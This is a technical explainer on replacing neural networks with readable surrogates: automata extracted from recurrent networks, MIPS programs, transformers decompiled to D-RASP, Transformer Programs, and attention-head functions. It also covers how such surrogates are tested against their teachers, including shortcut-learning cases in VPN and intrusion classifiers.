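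Extraction usually worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. For 36 of 54 randomly generated languages, the extracted automaton exactly matched the language the network had been trained on. The size of the hidden state made little difference. With 500 units per layer, ten-state automata still agreed with their networks on at least 99.9% of strings at every tested length up to 1,000.

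### Perfect test scores, wrong strings

The counterexamples are useful even when extraction fails. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses that made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

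L* did not extract a usable automaton from this network. After about three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance. The target language is simple, so the automaton's size came from the complicated function the network had learned. A very large automaton can therefore be a sign that the network has not learned the target language.

Another network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses among ordinary letters, with no errors on about 44,600 training strings. No finite-state machine can do this for unlimited nesting, because it can't count without limit. Each counterexample let L* handle one more level of nesting, up to depth 8, compared with 2 or 3 using random sampling. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

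All these methods assume a fairly small alphabet. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extends extraction to very large or even infinite alphabets, so it covers networks that read lists of decimal numbers.

### MIPS: formulas instead of a table

Automata represent arithmetic inefficiently. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and the task is to add the last two, an automaton needs a separate state for each of the 10,000 possible pairs, while a program can store the two numbers in variables and add them.

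In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) presented MIPS ("mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis"), a method that looks for discrete variables in a recurrent network's hidden state. It trains the network on a task, simplifies its weights, maps the hidden states to bits or whole numbers, finds formulas for the resulting lookup tables, and puts the formulas into a Python template.

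MIPS trains its own networks rather than starting from an existing one. Five numbers fix a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million allowed combinations from smallest to largest, by depth first, then by the length of the hidden state, then by width. It trains five networks of one size and tests them on batches of 65,536 examples. If none is perfect, it tries a size further up the ranking. Once a size works, it uses binary search to look for the lowest rank that also works.

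The search can choose a network with a wide layer because its ranking gives fewer hidden numbers priority over narrower layers. For the parity of the last two bits, it chose one hidden number and a layer of 229 units. For the parity of the last three bits, it chose two hidden numbers and five units.

This step limits what MIPS can replace. Someone who already has a large recurrent network would have to train a new, small one on the same task or apply the later steps to the large one, an approach Michaud and colleagues did not test.

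**Cleaning up the weights.** Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose a network keeps a running total by adding 0.37 times each input to its hidden number and dividing by 0.37 at the output. Rescaling the hidden number gives a network that simply adds the input. In general, one can multiply the hidden state by any invertible matrix A and adjust the weights around it to compensate. If W is the matrix that carries the hidden state from one step to the next, V the input weights and U the output weights, the change is

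$$W \to AWA^{-1}, \qquad V \to AV, \qquad U \to UA^{-1}.$$

Training ends up at an arbitrary one of these equivalent versions. MIPS moves to a simpler one through five transformations, always in the same order:

1. *Whitening* rescales the hidden state so that it varies equally in all directions. Its only purpose is to make the next calculation more stable.
2. *Jordan normal form* chooses A so that the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible. Numbers that can't be separated form chains, in which each one passes its value to the next.
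3. *The Toeplitz transformation* uses the freedom that remains within each chain to simplify how the input enters it.
4. *De-biasing* removes constants that have no effect on later steps and moves them to the output.
5. *Quantization* rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The second transformation is delicate because a chain exists only if certain quantities are exactly zero, and in a trained network they never are. An exact calculation would treat 0.0001 as nonzero and return a completely different form. MIPS therefore uses a generous tolerance of 0.7 when deciding what counts as zero.

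The effect is easiest to see when the task is to sum the last five numbers. In the two programs below, x is the current input. All updates in a column happen at once, using the old values.

| | Without clean-up | With clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
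| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

Both are correct. The second plainly stores the last five inputs and adds them up. In the first, d is always 483 minus the answer, which takes several lines of algebra to discover. The clean-up didn't reach every published program, though. The list of finished programs in the paper's appendix still has a tangled version of this one. (The preprint's caption mistakenly labels both programs "top". The version that Michaud and colleagues published in the journal *Entropy* in December 2024 corrects this, and the tangled program is the one without clean-up.)

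**From hidden states to bits.** MIPS next runs the network on many examples and checks whether the hidden states form tight clusters. If the number of clusters is a power of two, it treats each cluster as a combination of bits. It tries every way of assigning combinations to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 possible assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This growth may be why MIPS succeeded on the parity of the last three bits, with a program that stores three bits, but failed on the parity of the last four.

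If the hidden states lie on a regular grid, or lattice, each one can be written as whole numbers. Suppose a single hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between pairs are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, all multiples of 1.5, so the spacing is 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. The missing 3 doesn't matter, because it corresponds to a hidden value of 4.7, which never came up in the examples.

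The spacing is the greatest common divisor of the gaps, which Euclid's algorithm finds by repeated division with remainder. With two hidden numbers, the gaps are arrows in a plane, and MIPS compares the areas of the parallelograms that pairs of arrows span. For example, the arrows (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) span parallelograms with areas of 6, 2 and 3. The greatest common divisor of these areas is 1, so each cell of the lattice has an area of 1. Adding the first two arrows gives (2, 3), which spans an area of 1 with (1, 1). Repeatedly subtracting one of these two arrows from the other, as long as the result is shorter, leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which generate the ordinary square grid.

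Hidden states are noisy, and Euclid's algorithm handles noise badly. Gaps of 1.52 and 1.49 should both count as 1.5, but the exact algorithm would return a spacing of 0.01. MIPS therefore stops when the remainder falls below a tolerance. It tries many tolerances and chooses the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the whole numbers and the remaining errors.

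**Finding formulas.** The network is now a pair of lookup tables over bits or whole numbers, one for f and one for g. For bits, MIPS first writes out all the cases in which the answer is 1. If the answer depends only on the number of 1s in the input, it also writes a formula using that count. It then returns the shortest formula that works. For whole numbers, it fits a linear formula if the table is linear. Otherwise it tries every expression of up to six symbols, built from operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. If nothing fits, it inserts a placeholder, which makes the finished program wrong.

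The network for adding two binary numbers shows all of this working. Its hidden states form four clusters, which means two bits. With the layout condensed, MIPS's program is:

```python
def add(s, t):
    a, b, ys = 0, 0, []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        a, b = b ^ c ^ d, b + c + d > 1
        ys.append(a)
    return ys
```

The sign ^ means "exactly one of the two", so a is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The variable b is the carry, which is 1 when at least two of them are. For 3 + 1, the input lists, lowest digit first, are 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first two pairs each give 0 and carry 1, and the third gives 1. The result, 0, 0, 1, is 4. Engineers call this design a ripple-carry adder. The network learned it from examples alone, and Michaud and colleagues obtained a machine-checked proof that the program adds correctly.

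Other programs are correct but odd. The program for the bitwise AND of two lists should need no memory, yet MIPS's version stores two bits, updates one of them with a six-case formula, and then combines them. The extra cases probably reflect traces of earlier inputs in the network's single hidden number. The program for "repeat the current number" stores 99 − x and then subtracts it from 99.

### What MIPS solved

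Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list. MIPS solved 32 of them, meaning its program was right on every test example. The recurrent networks were also perfect on these tasks, so a program's fidelity to its network equals its accuracy, and the successful extractions lost no accuracy on the test data. The paper doesn't report how close the programs came on the other 30 tasks.

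The journal version also lists which kind of formula search was responsible for each task, and this changes the picture considerably:

| Formula search | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formulas | 18 | 17 |
| Formulas over bits | 15 | 10 |
| Search over general expressions | 27 | 5 |
| None suitable | 2 | 0 |

The linear group includes summing the last few numbers and repeating an earlier number. MIPS is thus nearly reliable when the network's arithmetic is linear and mostly fails when it isn't. The limit of six symbols probably contributes to the failures. For example, the larger of a and b is half of a + b + |a − b|, which is too long, and MIPS missed both the running maximum and the running minimum.

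The 52% success rate also covers only tasks that the networks learned perfectly. Michaud and colleagues discarded any task on which training never reached 100% accuracy, and they don't say how many there were. Someone with a new task might find that no small recurrent network learns it perfectly.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest language model in January 2024, attempted the same tasks. It received example lists, had to state a formula and write Python code, and got three attempts. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS missed. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and 19 tasks were solved by neither.

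The comparison was not very even, because the networks trained on 10,000 or 20,000 batches of 4,096 examples, while the language model had a few short lists. The language model's results also seem partly due to luck, since it found the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three.

### Two ways to fail

Michaud and colleagues attribute most failures to one of two causes. In the first, the hidden states lie almost on a lattice, but noise or curvature in the network puts a few of them at the wrong point, so the lookup table contains some wrong entries. On the task |current number| − |previous number|, a person can still see the formula in the table, but MIPS fails to find it because it accepts only formulas that fit every entry. Michaud and colleagues suggest training on a narrower range of numbers, which should keep the lattice cleaner.

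The second cause is that the network doesn't use whole numbers. This is why MIPS fails on the majority tasks, where the network has to output the most frequent number so far. A network might, for example, store the proportion of ones it has seen. Within the first ten bits, this proportion can take 33 different values, such as 1/3, 2/7 and 5/9. The largest spacing that fits them all is 1/2520, so a lattice finder would return either whole numbers as large as 2520 or nothing useful. A program with an ordinary decimal variable could do the same calculation in one line. Michaud and colleagues propose adding such variables to MIPS and extending it to other kinds of network.

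### After MIPS

The most direct successor is *Weights to Code*, which applies the same idea to a transformer designed for extraction, whose variables can be decimal numbers. It reports on 24 of its tasks as whole-number problems and copies the MIPS scores from 2024. The new method's programs are perfect on 20 of the 24, and MIPS's on 21. The difference is binary addition, where the new method scores 0.99. (Two of the tasks credited to MIPS, the maximum and the minimum of the last two numbers, aren't among the 62 in the MIPS paper.)

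The new method also failed on the three tasks that MIPS missed, with accuracies of 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on binary division by three and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field. Its advance is on five tasks with decimal numbers, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, where its programs had typical errors below 0.01. Its results do not include the majority tasks, so it is unclear whether decimal variables would fix them.

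The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now mostly of historical interest. The journal version repeated it unchanged at the end of 2024, and *Weights to Code* makes no comparison with a language model. Current models write far more difficult programs than these, so the 13 tasks are very little help in judging what such a model would miss today. Anyone who only wants code for a task like these would do better to ask a language model. Extracting a program from a network is useful for recording what that particular network computes. Michaud and colleagues describe MIPS as a proof of principle, not as a competitor to other ways of generating programs.

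Recent work has mostly moved to transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes rewriting small trained transformers as readable programs.

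## Turning a transformer into a program

A recurrent network compresses all the input it has processed into one hidden state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for each *token* in the sequence and passes information directly between tokens. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words.

The list for a token starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token's identity and one for its position. In each layer, several *attention heads* add information from other positions to the list, then a small feedforward network processes each position separately and adds its output. After the last layer, the transformer turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

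An attention head compares a *query* computed at the current position with a *key* computed at each position it can attend to. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, called the head's *attention pattern*. The head uses these weights to average the *values*, which hold the information it copies from each position.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted automata from recurrent networks, turned these steps into a programming language called RASP in 2021. Its `select` operation takes a rule for matching queries with keys and returns an attention pattern. `aggregate` uses the pattern to average values, and element-wise operations represent the feedforward layers. For example, selecting the position before the current one and aggregating the tokens there gives every position a copy of the previous token. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler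 that turns such programs into the weights of a working transformer. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) noted in *Learning Transformer Programs* that there was no clear way to convert an arbitrary transformer into a program.

### An exact program with 16 million lines

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues developed a way to translate small transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, into programs in a language called D-RASP. D-RASP keeps RASP's operations but uses softmax weights, as real attention heads do.

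The main obstacle to an exact rewriting is *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean from each list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole list, which makes it impossible to separate each part's contribution to the result. Bakalova and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant. If the network still gives the same answers, the rest of the calculation splits into separate terms.

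Take one head in the first layer. Let $t_i$ be a vector that marks which token is at position i, and $p_i$ one that marks the position itself. E and P are the matrices that hold the learned vectors for tokens and positions, and Q and K compute the head's queries and keys. The head's score for looking from position i to position j is then

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_j + P p_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first is $t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_j$. The matrix in brackets is a table with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. The table is the same size whether the network uses 16 or 256 numbers per token. Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line in the program. Two `aggregate` lines then collect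 the tokens and the positions that the head attends to.

The next layer works the same way but has more variables to combine, so the program grows exponentially with the number of layers, as a tree does in the exact conversion of a ReLU network. With four heads per layer, the first layer turns two variables into ten, because each head adds a new version of every existing variable. Splitting the feedforward layer into one function per variable doubles that to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which comes to 16 million lines in total.

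A network that finds the most frequent character in a string becomes a program of 56 lines if it has one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines if it has four such layers.

### Pruning it to three lines

Bakalova and colleagues never write the long program out. They prune in three rounds, first cutting connections between whole heads and feedforward layers, then single variables, and finally single `select` lines. Every connection has a gate, and closing the gate replaces whatever flows through it with a learned constant. Training adjusts all the gates together to minimise

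(difference between the pruned and the original output probabilities) + λ × (expected number of open gates).

This is a causal test, because a connection is kept only if removing it changes the output enough. A larger λ gives a shorter program with lower fidelity. The researchers try many values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs. The whole answer must match, so one wrong number in a copied list of 100 counts as a disagreement.

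For the most frequent character, the networks with one and four layers both shrink to the same three lines. Leaving out the treatment of the start marker and the separator, they are:

```python
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means no selector is left, so every position gets the same weight and a1 holds the share of each character so far. The second line uses each share as that character's score. For "banana", with a start marker before it and a separator after it, the shares are 3/8 for a, 2/8 for n and 1/8 for b, so the program outputs a.

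The expression `inp==out` is a *primitive*, a named rule from a library. After pruning, the program still contains tables of learned numbers, and the method tries to replace each with a primitive such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before query". It accepts the first primitive that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's fidelity. If none does, it pushes the table's entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers, which makes the table easier to read.

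The program for copying a list without repeated numbers consists entirely of primitives. Suppose the list is 5, 9, 2. The program first stores the previous token at every position, so the position of the 9 stores a 5 and the position of the 2 stores a 9. After writing the 5 in its copy, it looks for the position that stores a 5, finds the 9 there and writes it. This works because no number occurs twice. Interpretability researchers had already found the same mechanism, which they call an *induction head*, in real language models.

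### Which networks it worked on

Bakalova and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Theorists had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on the tasks that have short RASP programs, so the team expected to be able to decompile only the networks that generalised. The results for the eleven algorithmic tasks matched this almost exactly. On eight, at least one network generalised, and the method extracted a program for each of these tasks. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying lists with repeats), no network generalised and the method failed.

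The results were weaker for 17 *formal languages*, sets of strings defined by a rule, where the network had to predict which symbols could come next. The method decompiled networks for nine of the 14 languages on which they generalised, and for none of the three on which they did not.

Two of the failures are on parity and on bit strings without three 0s in a row, problems that tiny automata solve. On parity, the best transformer was right on 94% of lists at the lengths it had trained on and on 63% of the longest ones. On the bit strings, the transformer was perfect at every length, but it still could not be turned into a D-RASP program because its answers changed too much when layer normalisation became linear.

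The random starting weights matter too. When the researchers retrained one network design per task ten times, only one of the ten counting networks generalised. The link between generalising and decompiling was also weaker in these runs. On a task with three interleaved majority votes, the method decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalised. On a task of copying lists in which numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbouring numbers cannot, all ten generalised and the method decompiled seven.

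Someone who needs a replacement only for short inputs can prune the network on short inputs alone. Of six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest inputs, three became decompilable this way and three did not.

### What the programs lost

The 90% threshold applies to the pruned program, and swapping in primitives can lower fidelity further. In this table, the network's accuracy is measured on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens, and the other columns cover all lengths up to 150.

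| Task | Network's accuracy | Fidelity after pruning | Fidelity with primitives | Final program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character (1 layer) | 98.4% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Copying without repeats | 99.1% | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Counting from one number to another (2 layers) | 99.3% | 94% | 86% | 86% |
| Three interleaved majority votes (2 layers) | 91.7% | 92% | 80% | 77% |
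| Three interleaved majority votes (4 layers) | 97.9% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Fidelity and accuracy both averaged 95% across all the decompiled networks, though two of the programs in the table fell below the researchers' own threshold. These averages are good evidence about how the networks work, but a sorting program that gets one list in ten wrong is a poor replacement for a network that gets almost none wrong.

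The 94% fidelity in the copying row is inconsistent with the accuracy figures. The network was right on at least 99% of lists at every length, and the program was right on all of them after rounding. Two correct copies of a list are identical, so fidelity should be about 99%.

Many of the programs also still contain learned parts. Primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the projections onto output scores and only 19% of the feedforward operations. The researchers work out what the remaining feedforward operations do from sample inputs. One example is a four-line program for brackets nested at most four deep, written with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. Its first line computes the shares of a, b and the start marker, and its second line is a learned function. From samples, they read off that it allows another a when

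share of a − share of b < 4 × share of the start marker.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share is the unit for counting. After "a a b", the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The shares of "a" and "b" differ by one unit, which means that one bracket is open and another may follow. This rule explains the learned function, but the program still runs the function itself. Anyone who replaced the function with the rule would have to measure fidelity again.

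A program with few lines can also be complex. The program for copying lists with unique neighbouring pairs has nine lines, but one of them uses a table that compares every possible triple of numbers with every other. With 16 different numbers, the table has over 16 million entries. A version of the same network saved earlier in training gave a simpler program without this table, with a fidelity of 99% compared with 91% for the nine-line program.

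### Transformers built to convert

Friedman and colleagues avoid decompilation by restricting the transformer before training so that each part corresponds to a piece of code. In their *Transformer Programs*, every head and feedforward layer reads only a few variables and writes its result to its own named variable. Each head has a rule that pairs each query value with one key value. Some heads copy a variable from the nearest matching position, and others count the matches. Each feedforward layer reads two variables, so a lookup table can describe it completely.

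Gradient descent cannot choose between discrete options directly, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options, and a falling temperature gradually concentrates the weight on one. A fixed procedure then converts the finished discrete network into a Python program that computes exactly the same outputs. Performance is lost before this conversion, because the restricted network is harder to train and because a mixture can work better than any single option in it.

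On seven small tasks, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the best programs scored above 99% on five, 98.4% on a sixth and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most of these tasks, and the gap widened with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, to more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, since they could write perfect programs by hand for many of the tasks that the trained programs failed to solve.

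The restrictions did not lower performance on one real language task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. The program scored 76.1 out of 100 on the F1 measure, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. The restricted network and the ordinary transformer were both small and learned from about 14,000 sentences.

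The scores on the small tasks count individual output tokens, which makes some programs look much better than they are. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks and also counted how often the whole answer was right. These are their best results for four tasks, before they changed the training examples:

| Task | Output tokens right | Whole answers right |
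|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers, with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding two numbers | 75.1% | 2.7% |

The numbers to be added had only one or two digits, whereas MIPS had extracted a program from a recurrent network that adds binary numbers of any length. Lee and colleagues raised addition to 76.3%, and addition with hints to 84.2%, with larger networks and a better mix of short and long numbers in the training data.

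They also measured how much accuracy is lost when the choices become discrete. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one addition network got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. Further training, until the choices were nearly discrete, gave a final accuracy of 56.1%. On a task of counting how many symbols share the same frequency, five networks all exceeded 99.8% in the mixed state, but only one of the five final programs was perfect.

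The resulting code can be hard to follow. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines that relies on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. The program decompiled from an ordinary transformer is only five lines long and sorts lists of up to 150 numbers, but it makes more mistakes. The frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues studied have over 2,000 lines each. They could trace individual errors through the code, such as a correct count that pushed the final score towards the wrong symbol, but they did not recover the whole algorithm.

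Two later designs take the same approach. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) moves to discrete choices more smoothly and changes how the heads choose positions. When Lee and colleagues implemented its changes for frequency ranking, the share of correct tokens fell from 82% to 65% on average. They tested only one task and one network size, so this is weak evidence about the design in general. *Weights to Code*, the successor to MIPS, also trains a transformer built to be read as a program. Like MIPS, all three designs require training a new network.

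### Python functions for the heads of a language model

The networks so far were small, and most of them learned a single task. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, worked with four general language models: BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) and a version of Llama with 3 billion. They replaced a much smaller part of each. For every attention head, they had another language model write a Python function that takes a sentence and returns the head's attention pattern:

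1. Run the model on simple stories and record each head's patterns.
2. Put a summary of the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt, and ask Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, for a function that reproduces them.
3. Run the function, show Claude the sentences on which it did best and worst, and ask for one revision.
4. Collect the functions for all heads in a library, and give each head whichever function fits it best.

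The library has 1,664 functions, one per head, and cost about $150. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best function was one Claude had written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues score each function by overlap. If A is the real pattern and Â the predicted one, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

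For example, suppose a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, and the function puts all its weight on the first. The minimums add up to 0.7 and the maximums to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Because the weights in each row add up to 1, an overlap of 70% means that about 18% of the attention is on the wrong tokens. The best functions reached an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. The paper's appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%) without explaining the difference. BERT's heads, which can also look at later words, were the hardest to fit.

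To test the functions, the researchers inserted them into the running models in place of the real patterns, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, which would take a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. The test used the same kind of stories that the functions came from.

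They also ran the altered models on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, where replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the scores. But each test had only 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 points at a score of 50%, and a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

Some of the replaced heads contributed little to the model's performance. In TinyLlama, deleting the heads that the functions fit best raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, up to about a quarter of all heads. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion did about as well as replacement until roughly a third of TinyLlama's heads or about half of GPT-2's were gone. Hayes and colleagues think that many of these heads look mostly at the first token and contribute very little. For such heads, a good score is not evidence that the function has captured anything useful.

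In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing attention heads with the functions raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did at every level tested, so the functions do carry information. Using functions of the wrong type was far worse than deleting the heads, and raised perplexity more than tenfold after only 5% to 10% of the heads were replaced.

Even a perfect set of functions would replace only the attention patterns. The model would still have to compute the values that each head copies and run all its feedforward layers. In a GPT-2 layer, queries and keys account for about a sixth of the weights, so replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads would make only about 4% of the layers' weights unnecessary. The functions can also call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard parsers are small trained networks.

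### The rest of the language model

Decompiling the whole of GPT-2 would mean starting from a much longer program. The formula that gives 16 million lines for four layers of four heads gives about $6 \times 10^{32}$ for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The pruning method never writes these lines out, but it depends on being able to remove nearly all of them. Layer normalisation may be less of a problem. Bakalova and colleagues cite work by Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models up to the largest GPT-2 to run with a linear version of it, with little loss in performance.

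Bakalova and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training text covers so much, from grammar to facts about the world. Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a complete symbolic algorithm for predicting the next token is hard to write down, and that a search for the parts of the network responsible for this prediction may return the entire network.

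Induction heads in real models suggest that a language model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Bakalova and colleagues leave testing this to future work. Such a program could replace the model only on inputs that require just that task, and something would have to recognise those inputs first.

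## Testing the replacement and proving things about it

An extracted tree or program is ordinary code, so one can test it like any other software before switching the network off. If it is simple enough, one can also prove that a particular failure is impossible. It makes sense to run the cheap checks first:

1. Measure accuracy or return on fresh inputs, as well as fidelity.
2. Sort the disagreements with the teacher by region and by cost.
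3. Search for inputs on which the surrogate and the teacher differ.
4. Test both on data from a different source.
5. Prove the properties that matter most.
6. Repair what fails, and repeat the checks.

### Fresh runs

Fresh inputs are those not used to extract, prune or choose the surrogate. The usual test for a significant difference is a poor way to approve a replacement, because it rarely finds a difference when the test set is small. In a *non-inferiority test*, the tester sets the largest acceptable drop in performance in advance, and the surrogate passes only if the data rule out a larger one.

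Suppose the acceptable loss is 5 points of return, and the surrogate scores 3 points below its teacher with a standard error of 2. The difference is not significant under the ordinary test. But the true loss could plausibly be as high as 3 + 1.64 × 2 = 6.3 points, so the surrogate fails the non-inferiority test and needs either more test episodes or improvement. Ringer and Tokic use a test of this kind to decide whether to keep each simplification of a tree.

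Some failures are too rare to find in any practical number of runs. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 21 cart-pole trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly perfect returns. The deepest of these failed before step 200 from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding the fault.

### Where the disagreements are

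Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, extracted a tree for each drone in a simulated team. The drones exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. With five drones, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions.

Of the disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded states, with at least three other drones in message range. Only 7% of them, or about 0.15% of all decisions, occurred when another drone was within two cells. The trees should therefore be nearly as good as the networks at avoiding collisions but worse at tasks that need coordination, which is roughly what Farooq and Iqbal found. The collision probability per episode was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks, while the probability of capturing all three targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2%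 for the networks.

Some disagreements also do more harm than others. If the teacher is a policy with a Q-function, V − Q gives the return lost by each disagreement, and a person can inspect the largest losses first. For a classifier, the harm depends on the class. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov et al., 2022) uses a popular network traffic dataset whose test portion has about 680,000 records of one attack and only three of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak its memory contents. A surrogate that missed all three would lose less than 0.001 percentage points of fidelity.

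### Inputs that separate the surrogate from its teacher

The comparison of two machines that Weiss and colleagues used on recurrent networks searches for such inputs automatically. For other surrogates, a person can build them by reading the surrogate and changing only the features it tests. Jacobs and colleagues did this with trees from Trustee, their tool for showing network operators how a classifier makes its decisions. Trustee needs only the classifier's answers:

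1. Label the training data with the classifier.
2. Fit a tree to part of a random sample of the data, and test it on the rest of the sample.
3. Add the records that the tree got wrong to the data again, so that they come up more often, and return to step 2. After 50 rounds, keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
4. Prune it to the few branches that handle the most records.
5. Do all of this ten times, and return the tree that agrees most with the other nine.

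Step 5 guards against an unlucky run. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and extracted 50 trees from the same classifier, a few of them agreed with the others on only about 80% of records.

One of their classifiers was a published neural network that uses the first 784 bytes of a connection to decide whether the traffic goes through a VPN, a service that encrypts and redirects it. The extracted tree had only three tests, on bytes 43, 47 and 49, and its answers matched the network's perfectly on the test data.

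None of the three bytes has anything to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic began with an Ethernet header, and about 90% of the VPN recordings did not, so the same position held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was the protocol number (6 or 17) in most VPN recordings and part of a machine's hardware address in the other recordings. The tree classifies a record as VPN if this byte is at most 17, except in a few cases decided by the other two tests.

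Jacobs and colleagues then changed these three bytes in the VPN records to resemble ordinary traffic. The tree's rules would now misclassify every VPN record, but the network's score did not change. They went on to alter longer stretches of the input:

| Altered bytes | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

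The network had learned many such shortcuts, so losing three of the bytes did not hurt its accuracy. With the first 128 bytes altered, it was about as accurate as a coin toss. The tree shares the network's fault of relying on how the data was recorded, but lacks the spare shortcuts. It would therefore be a worse classifier than the network it replaced, even though its fidelity on the test data was perfect.

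### Data from elsewhere

Held-out records from the same dataset usually contain the same shortcuts, so measuring accuracy or fidelity on them can't reveal this kind of fault. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced a published intrusion detector that reads 4,480 bits from the first five packets of a connection. The detector scored 0.999 on its own test data. The first tests in the tree they extracted from it check the "time to live", a number that each router on a packet's path lowers by one.

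The attacks in this dataset came from outside the local network and the harmless traffic from inside. Many machines start a packet's time-to-live value at 64, or 01000000 in binary. After one router it is 63, or 00111111, so the second bit alone can reveal that a packet came from outside. Another branch of the tree recognised port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points, by the lack of a second packet.

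The researchers then tested the detector on 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, where most port scans do have a second packet. Its F1 score was 0.13 for port scans, 0 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.72 for harmless traffic. The labels came from another intrusion detection system, so some may be wrong, but that could hardly explain such a large drop. A tree that reproduces 99.9% of the detector's answers on the original data would be no more useful on the campus network.

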